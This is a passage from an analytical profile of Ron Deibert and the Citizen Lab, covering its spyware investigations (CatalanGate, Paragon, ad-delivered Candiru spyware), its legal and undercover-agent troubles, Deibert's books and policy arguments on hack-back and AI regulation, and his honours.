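In December 2022, the lab announced that it had misidentified a person in its *CatalanGate Report* (2022) because of an error in how it labelled participants. According to the correction, a review found no similar errors in the other 64 cases, the number of infected people was unchanged, and the forensic method was not at fault. It is reasonable to distinguish the labelling error from the forensic method, but a correct test is of little use to someone if the lab attaches the result to the wrong name, and Amnesty's check of the method would not have caught this error.

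Campo's role is harder to dismiss. He told the Catalan parliament that the researchers merely certified what had happened, which he called "a democratic crisis" in Spain, ElNacional.cat reported. That description is a political judgement that phone logs cannot prove. His opinions could not have put traces of Pegasus on anyone's phone, but they may have affected whose phones the lab tested. A fieldworker with good contacts in the independence movement will find victims there and may miss others. Spain also had victims outside the lab's sample, including the hacked ministers.

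When a group of Spanish members of the European Parliament asked about the lab's independence, Deibert replied through the University of Toronto that there was no basis for their concerns. He has been more modest about the forensics, telling The Record that the researchers are "not 100% certain all the time" but would not declare a phone infected without confidence in the evidence. The critics have not shown that the phones were uninfected, but they have shown that the lab should have kept more distance from the people it was studying and that more of its cases need outside review.

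### Paragon

Paragon Solutions, another Israeli company, presented itself as a more responsible alternative to NSO. In January 2025, WhatsApp warned about 90 users that attackers had targeted them with Paragon's spyware, Graphite. In March, the lab reported traces of Graphite on the Android phones of people in Italy who had received the warning. It also reported suspected Paragon customers in Australia, Canada, Cyprus, Denmark, Israel and Singapore. In June, it confirmed infections on the iPhones of two European journalists.

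An Italian parliamentary committee partly confirmed the Citizen Lab's findings. It found that Italy's intelligence services had used Graphite spyware, with legal authorisation, against two activists who rescue migrants at sea. It found no evidence that they had used it against Francesco Cancellato, a journalist who had also received a warning from WhatsApp.

### Spyware in advertisements

In May 2026, Deibert told iMEdD that he was kept up at night by advertising intelligence, or ADINT, which is surveillance using location and identity data that companies collect for online advertising. Five months later, his lab reported that advertisements could also deliver spyware. The Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) calls the report the first technical demonstration of this outside a laboratory. Marczak is again the first author and Deibert the last.

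Most advertising space online is sold in auctions that take a fraction of a second. While a page or app loads, the auction sends potential buyers details about the user's device, sometimes including its location, so a buyer can bid to show an ad to one particular person. The winning ad can contain code that runs as soon as the ad appears.

The Israeli company Discover-Tech used both features. Kaňuchová (2026) explains in *Inside the Spyware Pipeline Hidden in Online Advertising* that Discover-Tech's customers could select a person by advertising ID, browser cookie or internet address. The advertisement then contacted the company's server, which checked whether the viewer was a target. Most viewers got an empty reply, so the advertising networks never handled the malicious code. A target got code that could lead to infection with Candiru's spyware without a click.

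The television network Al Jazeera gave the lab its network logs, which recorded devices contacting Discover-Tech, then a Candiru server that checked the devices, and then one that controlled the spyware. The researchers recovered a piece of the spyware from an infected computer. Discover-Tech had left nearly four billion records of its bids exposed online. It had won about 442 million advertising slots between March and June 2026.

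Rijo (2026), in *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack*, separates this direct evidence from what the lab inferred. The logs and the recovered software are strong evidence that Candiru attacked Al Jazeera. The lab's view that Discover-Tech existed mainly to serve spyware companies rests more on judgement. Satter (2026), in *Israeli firm used online ads to run vast spy operation, researchers say*, reports that Confiant, an advertising security company, also linked Discover-Tech to Candiru in its own investigation, but told Reuters that it could tie only a tiny fraction of the advertisements to Candiru. The rest could have served other kinds of tracking, and the lab says it found no sign of legitimate advertising. Discover-Tech did not answer the lab's questions. Google and the trade body IAB Europe removed it from their lists of approved vendors, where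 it had appeared since 2020.

News reports differ on the number of victims. Smalley's *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (2026) reported that the operation had infected devices used by at least 45 Al Jazeera journalists. The lab's figure is for devices that the attackers targeted in 2024 and 2025, and EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) notes that it is not a count of confirmed infections.

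The researchers could prove this attack because it ended with spyware on a device. Ordinary advertising intelligence needs no hacking and leaves nothing on the phone for an investigator to find. Deibert expects governments to move towards it as phones become more secure. If he is right, the lab will find less and less by checking phones.

### A lawsuit and undercover agents

Companies have challenged the lab in court. Netsweeper, a Canadian maker of filtering software, sued Deibert and the University of Toronto for defamation in January 2016, after the lab reported that the company's products were being used to censor the internet in Yemen during the civil war. Netsweeper sought 3.5 million Canadian dollars but dropped the case that April, so no court ruled on the report.

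Two months after the Abdulaziz report, undercover agents approached members of the lab and tried to learn about their private lives and current research, according to *The spy in the cell phone* (2019), an article in The Varsity, the University of Toronto's student newspaper. Deibert has said that the agents worked for Black Cube, an Israeli private intelligence firm. He had thought of the industry as a market for electronic spying, but after this episode he saw that the same kinds of clients could also hire people to discredit or manipulate their critics.

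Other investigators have become targets too. The lab found that someone had used Pegasus to hack Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek member of the European Parliament, while he sat on the committee investigating Pegasus. The attackers could have read the committee's confidential documents.

Deibert told iMEdD that threats are "part of the territory". The lab does not list its location at the university, and when he checks someone else's phone for spyware, he also checks his own.

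## What has Deibert argued in public, and what honours has he received?

When the Citizen Lab published its GhostNet findings in 2009, Deibert was already worried that armies would move into cyberspace. Within weeks, President Obama announced plans for a US military command for cyberspace, and Gordon Brown, the British prime minister, acknowledged that his government could launch cyberattacks. Deibert wanted an arms control agreement, and told Mitrovica that Canada should bring the major powers together to write a "Treaty of Cyberspace" committing them to protect the network for everyone. He also argued that Canada should push for an international authority to set rules on online crime, espionage and attacks that knock websites offline.

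Mitrovica expected critics to call the proposal naive and utopian. It needed the signatures of governments that were themselves spying and preparing attacks. Deibert had talked to some of the people involved, including American, Russian and British military and intelligence officials, because "you have to have a conversation with them". By 2026 he saw only "limited progress" in United Nations talks on rules for states, and he had stopped counting on the major powers. Between making the proposal and 2026, he wrote three books for general readers.

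### The books

In his book *Black Code* (2013), Deibert argues that powerful groups are fighting for control of the internet while most people take it for granted. According to the Citizen Lab's summary, criminal gangs such as Koobface look for victims on social media, while governments and corporations privately set the rules together. Much of the evidence comes from the lab's own cases. The book has the same title as a 2003 article in which Deibert warned that states were militarising cyberspace. Nicholas de Pencier turned the book into a feature-length documentary in 2016.

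*Reset* (2020), which Deibert also delivered as that year's Massey Lectures, an annual series on Canada's public broadcaster, CBC, focuses more on companies. In it he blames the business model of social media, often called surveillance capitalism, in which companies collect personal data and profit by using it to target advertisements. He gave a short version of the argument in The Source's *Defending human rights in the technological age* (2025). He said every app has a lower function, which is whatever the user wants it for, and a higher one, which is to learn as much as possible about the user. Alerts and vibrations keep people coming back, so the companies can collect more data.

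Deibert thinks the worst abuses happen when governments get hold of this data. In *Reset* he therefore argues for restraining both state and corporate power. The book also covers what the data economy does to the environment. He has since called for laws to oversee technology companies, which he describes as "black boxes".

In May 2026 he went further, telling iMEdD that the same business model was a major factor in the spread of authoritarianism, through a "self-propagating feedback loop" that gets harder to escape the deeper it goes. He said that he was not a Marxist and that the point was "just obvious".

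This isn't obvious, because Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which appear in some of the lab's best-known cases, were authoritarian long before social media existed. A government could also buy Pegasus even if targeted advertising had never existed. The argument is much stronger for advertising intelligence, which could not exist without the advertising market. Forensic work on phones cannot show whether social media has weakened democracy in other ways, such as by changing how people vote.

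*Chasing Shadows* (2025) is the most like a thriller of the three. Deibert argues that a private industry now sells governments the means to spy on almost anyone, and that the victims include the people who are supposed to hold those governments to account. He makes this argument by describing how his colleagues investigated the industry. GIJN's *‘Chasing Shadows’*, an interview by an international network of investigative journalists, includes some of the stories. One night, the team was reading a live log file and realised that a salesperson was demonstrating Cyberbit's spyware to Uzbekistan's security service. When an undercover agent tried to entrap John Scott-Railton, Scott-Railton arranged for the Associated Press to confront the agent at a New York restaurant.

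Deibert told GIJN that easily 40 companies hack phones for governments, and about as many track people through weaknesses in the phone networks' roaming system. He knew of at least six companies that sold advertising intelligence. In 2023, President Biden restricted US agencies from using commercial spyware linked to human rights abuses. The spyware company QuaDream also closed and, by Deibert's account, said the lab's reporting had finally caused it to shut down. Deibert considered these successes "minor victories" against a "tsunami" of covert surveillance.

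The publisher's page for *Chasing Shadows* (Deibert, 2025) quotes *The Spectator* calling the book "an utterly gripping, petrifying read". Publishers choose which reviews to quote, so this is weak evidence of how critics received it, but Deibert does seem to have wanted the book to be frightening. In Research2Reality's *Big Brother Is Watching… So What Do We Do?* (2019), he said the aim was to raise awareness, "indeed almost alarm people".

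Deibert's warnings sometimes go further than the evidence. In a CBC interview about the book, which the Citizen Lab quotes, he said of the latest spyware that "there is literally no defence against it". Yet he told GIJN that he always keeps his iPhone in Lockdown Mode, an Apple setting that limits what attackers can exploit, because the lab had not seen any spyware get past it. The second statement is more useful to a journalist at risk, who may not bother to turn on Lockdown Mode after hearing the first.

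The paperback came out in early 2026. Its new afterword describes "the disturbing descent into techno-fascism" that Deibert witnessed while travelling in the United States in spring 2025, according to Citizen Lab's *Chasing Shadows Out Now in Paperback* (2026).

### Who is the threat?

Deibert has distrusted unaccountable power for as long as he has written about the internet, and he says the distrust began earlier. He told iMEdD that as a boy in Vancouver he spent months watching the Watergate hearings, which gave him a lifelong interest in holding governments to account. He had wanted to be an investigative journalist, but a community college turned him down. He has changed his mind over the years about which governments are the problem.

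In 2009 Deibert focused mostly on authoritarian regimes. He told Mitrovica it was a "myth" that they would wither in the face of the internet, which had in some respects given them more control. By 2017 he was also criticising the security agencies of democracies. In an interview with Cole (2017), in *They're watching you*, he said that cybersecurity was a civilian matter because it affects everything people do, but that societies had handed it to "the world's least accountable agencies".

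His 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, "The Autocrat in Your iPhone", was about mercenary spyware. NPR's *Spyware's threat to democracies* (2022) summarises his view that democracies were starting to rely on it too, and that the lack of regulation would make this worse. He later told The Record that in most democracies, including Canada, many local police forces and other bodies below the national intelligence agencies could become customers, and that nobody oversees them properly.

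In 2026 he went further and told iMEdD that the spyware scandals were "symptomatic of a much deeper problem", meaning rising authoritarianism and the decline of the rule of law. This view complicates his argument, made to The Record, that spyware companies cannot police themselves and governments must step in. If governments are weakening their own checks and balances, they are unlikely to restrain a tool that helps them do it, so regulation would be least effective in the countries that most need it.

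Deibert predicts that governments will turn from phone hacking to advertising intelligence, which fits the high price of hacking. He told The Record that a way into an Apple device now costs something like $25 million because Apple keeps fixing the flaws. The lab's investigation of Webloc, an advertising intelligence product, found many countries that appeared to be customers. Deibert told iMEdD he would bet that Greek agencies were among the users of this technology, but this is a suspicion rather than a finding.

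The shift may be less complete than he suggests. Discover-Tech uses advertisements to deliver spyware, so governments may combine the two methods instead of giving one up.

### The United States

Deibert has become much more critical of the United States. In 2023 its government was leading the effort to restrict spyware. In the summer of 2025, he told TechCrunch that he saw a "descent into a kind of fusion of tech and fascism". In January 2026 he told *MIT Technology Review*, as quoted in Citizen Lab's *Meet the Man Hunting Spies in Your Smartphone* (2026), that he did not believe an institution like the Citizen Lab "could exist right now in the United States".

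Nobody can test that claim directly, but the state of similar groups is some evidence for it. Deibert told GIJN that many of them had depended on American public money, from the aid agency USAID or the National Endowment for Democracy, and were panicking because it was largely gone. But three private American foundations still support his own lab. Canada is also a less safe refuge than the comparison implies, given what Deibert has said about its police and Bill C-22.

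He is more careful when asked for a specific prediction. After the immigration agency ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, The Record asked him whether the Trump administration might use spyware against civil society. "I just don't know," he said, though he thought people should prepare for the worst.

His most detailed argument about the United States is in *The Perils of Privatized Cyberwarfare*, an essay published on 1 April (Deibert, 2026). In March, the Trump administration had released a cyber strategy that promised to "unleash the private sector" against adversary networks. Deibert feared that the administration would next authorise companies to carry out offensive cyber operations, which damage or disrupt a system, unlike espionage, which steals information from it. Private firms have long built weapons and software for the Pentagon, but letting them use force would be new.

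He gives several reasons against it. Military commanders must notify Congress of offensive operations, but company executives have no such duty, and Congress might need subpoenas to make them talk. The firms best qualified for the work are the mercenary spyware companies, so the government would have an incentive to lift its sanctions on NSO Group, which by then had American owners led by a former US ambassador to Israel. Companies would also hoard zero-days, which are software flaws the manufacturer doesn't know about, leaving them open for criminals and foreign governments to find, including flaws in power grids and water plants.

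The best part of the essay draws on the lab's own experience. Spyware companies promise that nobody can trace their operations, but the Citizen Lab has repeatedly mapped their servers and identified their customers. Deibert argues that if a university group can do this, a hostile intelligence agency can too. Hackers have also broken into such companies. In 2015, leaked internal files from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware vendor, exposed its government clients and contracts. A leak from a company carrying out attacks could reveal military plans.

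The essay is less convincing when it contrasts profit-seeking firms with government personnel, whose training, Deibert argues, makes misconduct and failures of oversight "exceptions to the rule". Nine years earlier, he had called security agencies the least accountable in the world. Both views can be true, since weak oversight is still better than none, but the essay makes government oversight look stronger than he has usually found it.

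He also says little about why anyone would want companies involved. In *Partners or Provocateurs?*, a study of the risks and benefits, Seymour and Wales (2025) explain that US officials were reconsidering the government's monopoly on such operations because attacks by states and criminals were growing in scale and sophistication. Deibert would limit technology companies to mostly legal means of disruption, such as closing accounts and suing attackers. These may do little against a criminal group in a country that won't cooperate with foreign courts.

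The administration adopted a version of the idea. On 12 August 2026, Trump signed a memorandum to set up a programme in which vetted American companies may carry out covert and destructive cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, according to PostQuantum's *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back*, a commentary by another opponent of the policy. The programme is narrower than what Deibert had warned about because it targets only criminals. But he had also pointed out that Russia, China and Iran use hacking companies in ways that blur the line between the state and organised crime, so an attack on a gang could be an attack on a government's contractor.

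In the essay, Deibert calls for an alliance of "constitutional republics" that would jointly outlaw cyber mercenaries and set themselves apart from authoritarian states. He also wants far more money for independent watchdogs, which would include his own lab. Agreement among the remaining democracies is a more realistic goal than the treaty of 2009, when he hoped the major powers would agree on rules for everyone. However, Spain, Greece and Italy would be natural members of the alliance, and all three have had spyware scandals of their own.

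He has also asked the security industry to change. In *The threat intelligence industry has a blind spot* (Potter, 2026), he says that security companies overlook attacks on civil society in their commercial reports on hacking, so the businesses that buy the reports get an incomplete picture.

### AI

Deibert has treated AI mainly as adding to problems he was already working on. When The Record asked how it would contribute to spyware, he said it "just makes everything faster". An attacker could use it to research a target and find software flaws more quickly. He told GIJN he expected a "huge bonanza" of companies combining AI with advertising intelligence, which would put many more people under surveillance. This makes sense, because location records on millions of people are of little use until a person or a program sorts through them.

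In his essay on cyberwarfare, Deibert also warns of escalation. He writes that companies will want to use AI to cut costs and impress customers, and that if they let autonomous systems carry out attacks, the attacks and counterattacks "could take on a life of their own". He gives no example.

In a September 2025 article for *The Globe and Mail*, Deibert argued that AI needs more regulation and that its efficiency is part of the danger. Propaganda campaigns once took a lot of time and people, he argued, but start-ups now sell "industrial-scale ideological manipulation as a service", according to Citizen Lab's *Canada’s New Minister of AI Must Not Be Naive to Its Harms* (2025). The next month he told the *Financial Post* that it was "astonishing" how the industry could "experiment on human populations" while "largely unrestrained", according to Citizen Lab's *Canada isn’t doing its part to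 stop AI government surveillance* (2025).

The minister was Evan Solomon, a former journalist and Canada's first minister of AI. In autumn 2025 he held a "30-day national sprint" to help renew the country's AI strategy. Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, reports that he gave 28 AI leaders from various fields the month of October to gather ideas and invited the public to send in their own.

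Deibert refused to take part. He and other researchers at the lab signed an open letter asking the government to extend the deadline, rewrite the public survey and appoint a more representative task force. According to the Citizen Lab (2025), the signatories called the consultation a "facade for manufacturing consent for a harmful preordained agenda" and said they would hold a "People's Consultation on AI" instead. The People's Consultation took submissions until 15 March 2026, according to Citizen Lab's *Counterintelligence for civil society* page. Deibert told *The Walrus*, a Canadian magazine, that he did not want to "lend credibility to such flawed processes", as quoted in Citizen Lab's *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?* (2026). He wanted much more transparency from AI companies and an update to Canada's privacy laws.

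The government's case was partly economic. Canada's productivity has been sluggish, and Solomon expected AI to improve it if people were willing to use it. The same *Walrus* article, *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI* (in Unpublished's copy), reports that he wanted regulation to be "light, tight, and right", because too much of it can drive away companies and investment. It also cites a 2025 poll in which 85 per cent of Canadians wanted the government to regulate AI for safe and ethical use. The poll shows that Deibert's general position is popular, but not how much regulation would cost.

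The government also asked task force member Taylor Owen for advice on safe AI and public trust. In *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, Owen (2026) used the invitation to write about what democratic governance of AI requires. A critic could therefore get concerns like Deibert's into the process. The objection to taking part is that a government can point to the critics it consulted and then ignore them.

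The strategy was out by June 2026, but it did not persuade the doubters. Unpublished's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* includes a call for Solomon to rethink his approach to regulation and start with a proper public debate. The signatories had predicted roughly this outcome, though it does not prove that Solomon had made up his mind before the sprint began.

### Honours

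Deibert has received several government honours, although his work often embarrasses governments. In 2013, Ontario appointed him to the Order of Ontario, and he received the Queen Elizabeth II Diamond Jubilee Medal. According to his Citizen Lab biography, he was honoured for being "among the first to recognize" and act against growing threats to "communications rights, openness and security worldwide". In December 2022, the Governor General announced his appointment as an Officer of the Order of Canada, the second-highest rank in the country's main civilian order.

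Deibert's book *Reset* won the 2021 Shaughnessy Cohen Prize for Canadian political writing. In 2014, he received the Neil Postman Award for his career as a public intellectual. That award is more closely connected to his early work. Postman was an American critic of television who followed McLuhan, and the award comes from the Media Ecology Association, whose members study media as environments, much as Deibert did in his dissertation.

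Deibert won two teaching awards at the University of Toronto in 2002, a year after he founded the Citizen Lab. The university later recognised his influence on public policy and his impact outside academia. In 2020 the International Studies Association, the main scholarly body in his field, gave him two distinguished scholar awards. He had by then been publishing on international relations for more than 20 years.

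In 2015, Deibert accepted the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Pioneer Award on behalf of the Citizen Lab. His biography lists the 2010 Vox Libera Award, from Canadian Journalists for Free Expression, among his honours, but the university announced it as an award to the lab.

Simon Fraser University awarded Deibert its Sterling Prize in Support of Controversy in 2025, though a headline in The Source named the Citizen Lab as the recipient. Deibert told the paper that he was "one component of a community" and that the prize recognised his whole team. He said he was also glad of the public recognition because many "bad people in the world" dislike the lab's work.
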